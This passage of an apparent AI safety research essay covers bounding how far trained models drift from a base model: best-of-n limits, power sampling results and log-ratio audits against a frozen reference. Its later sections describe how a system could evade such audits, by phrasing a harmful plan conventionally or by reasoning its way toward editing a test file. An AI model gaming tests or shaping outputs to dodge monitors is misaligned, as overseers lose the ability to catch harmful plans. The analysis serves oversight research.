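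A better reference can improve both. A human programmer may finish the same 200-step task half the time, because people notice and correct their mistakes. Relative to that programmer, a system that always succeeds needs a ratio of only 2. The factor of a billion then comes from the base model's failure to imitate competent work, and records of human work could remove much of it. These records can't help with a task that no person has ever completed, because any tight ceiling relative to human behavior would rule out success.

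Best-of-n is also harder to apply to agents. A chatbot can write 64 drafts and show one, but an agent can't place 64 real trades and keep only one. It has to try them in a simulator first, and chance in the simulation affects which run is chosen. Kolb's proposal points out that selecting whole runs by their results can make a policy seek risks when outcomes depend partly on chance. If a gamble wins a fortune one time in 50 and usually loses, a winning run will often be the best of 64, even though the real trade will probably lose. The ceiling of 64 still applies to the choice of plan, but the chosen plan may not be a good one.

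### Drawing RL-level answers from untrained models

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to match RL without training or a checker. Their method, power sampling, is designed to draw each text with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model and α is 4. This favours texts that are already likely under the base model.

Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it ignores what follows. Suppose one opening leads to a single complete text with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two texts with probabilities of 30% each. Token-by-token sampling at the equivalent temperature picks the first opening 16% of the time. Power sampling picks it 61% of the time because it leads to the single most likely text.

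Nobody can compute the target probabilities exactly, since that would mean adding up p(y)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du instead write a draft, pick a random point in it, rewrite everything after that point, and accept or reject the new version according to the two versions' probabilities. They repeat this as the text grows block by block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

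| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matches RL on mathematics and science and outperforms it on programming, which this RL run did not train on. Low temperature alone gives most of the same improvement over the base model. Power sampling's largest lead over RL in the paper, 59.8 points on HumanEval with a Phi-3.5 model, mostly reflects a poor baseline, because RL had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

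Later work has made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduces Karan and Du's conclusions and finds smaller gains when the starting model has already been trained with RL. *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops several candidate texts in parallel, matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons and runs 7 to 40 times faster. In the results that *Sampling for Quality* (2026) collects for Qwen2.5-7B, all three samplers score between 70.6% and 71.6% on MATH500.

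The gains seem to shrink on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling improved MATH-500 scores by only 2 to 4 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and RL was still about 8 to 12 points ahead. On the 2024 AIME problems, power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for RL. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%.

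Power sampling removes one source of danger because it has no stated goal to exploit, but it doesn't keep a useful upper bound on the density ratio. Under the target distribution, the ratio for a text y is p(y)^(α−1) divided by the sum of p^α over all texts. Suppose the base model chooses between two tokens at each position, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If α = 4, the most likely text of 679 tokens, the average length of the sampler's MATH500 answers, becomes about 10^31 times as likely as under the base model.

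Much of that may be harmless wording. The formula also makes unlikely texts rarer, which rules out many strange outputs. The danger is a harmful plan that people nearly always express in the same words. Suppose the base model writes honest plans 99.99% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, and a single fraudulent template the other 0.01% of the time. The template is then about 100 times as likely as any one honest text. Even with no reward for fraud, power sampling produces the template 99% of the time, about 9,900 times as often as the base model does.

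If a sampler draws n complete texts independently from the unaltered base model and returns one of them, no text can become more than n times as likely as it was under that model, whatever rule picks the text. Karan and Du's sampler loses this bound because it writes its drafts at a low temperature and selects repeatedly as the text grows. Losing the bound may be unnecessary, since Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Talwar and others in which best-of-n recovered most of the gains from power sampling.

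### Auditing the log-ratio of each output

A developer who won't give up RL could keep a frozen reference model and use it to check the finished system. The reference model computes the probability of each reply given its prompt, which gives the log-ratio. This requires only one pass through the text, so it takes much less computing time than generating a reply. People can then review the replies with the highest log-ratios.

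Withholding every reply whose density ratio exceeds M could in principle restore the guarantee. By the same proof as for a quantilizer, the expected harm from the replies the system does send would be at most M times that of the reference. But an M of 100 allows a log-ratio of only 4.6 nats, and the measurements by Huan and colleagues suggest averages of about 84 nats for a 1,000-token mathematics answer and 19 nats for a reply to ordinary instructions. That limit would therefore block most long replies. A limit of 120 nats would let ordinary replies through, but M would then be about 10^52.

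The audit would still be useful for finding oddities. It would flag reasoning that mixes languages, or a file-deleting command that the reference gives one chance in a billion, since such a command can add as much as 20.7 nats to the log-ratio at a single point. Because the reference stays frozen, the log-ratios would also include drift that accumulates over several rounds of training.

Fluent harmful plans would be much harder to find. If the reference proposes a market-crashing plan once in a million replies and the system has learned to propose it every time in some situation, the plan adds only 13.8 nats to the log-ratio. Suppose the log-ratios of ordinary replies are normally distributed with a mean of 84 nats and a standard deviation of 15. If 100 of a million daily replies contain the plan in otherwise ordinary wording, reviewers who read the top 0.1% would see only one or two of them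 among about a thousand harmless replies, and would still have to recognise the plan as harmful.

Scoring each step separately makes this worse. In the silent-teacher experiment, the policy used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, after which the base model predicted more silence. An agent's reasoning can have the same effect. Once the agent has written several plausible sentences in favour of changing the test file, the command to change it is no longer unlikely under the base model. An audit therefore has to add up the log-ratios from the start of the task, including those for the reasoning.

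The choice of reference also determines what counts as an outlier. Talkie assigns markedly lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff, so if it were the reference, reviewers would mostly find replies about the modern world. A current base model avoids this, but it may give too much probability to harmful acts that other models wrote about, which lowers their log-ratios. Training the system to avoid being flagged would amount to a KL penalty on wording, and the system could lower its score by phrasing the same plan more conventionally.

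Auditing plans instead of texts would address the problem of wording. For a sample of tasks, the developer could draw 1,000 plans from the reference and ask reviewers whether the system's plan is among them. If it isn't, the reference probably produces that plan less than 0.3% of the time. This audit would expose a system that regularly crashes markets by a method the reference almost never produces, but not a fraud that appears in one of every 100 reference plans and that real traders commit once in a million.
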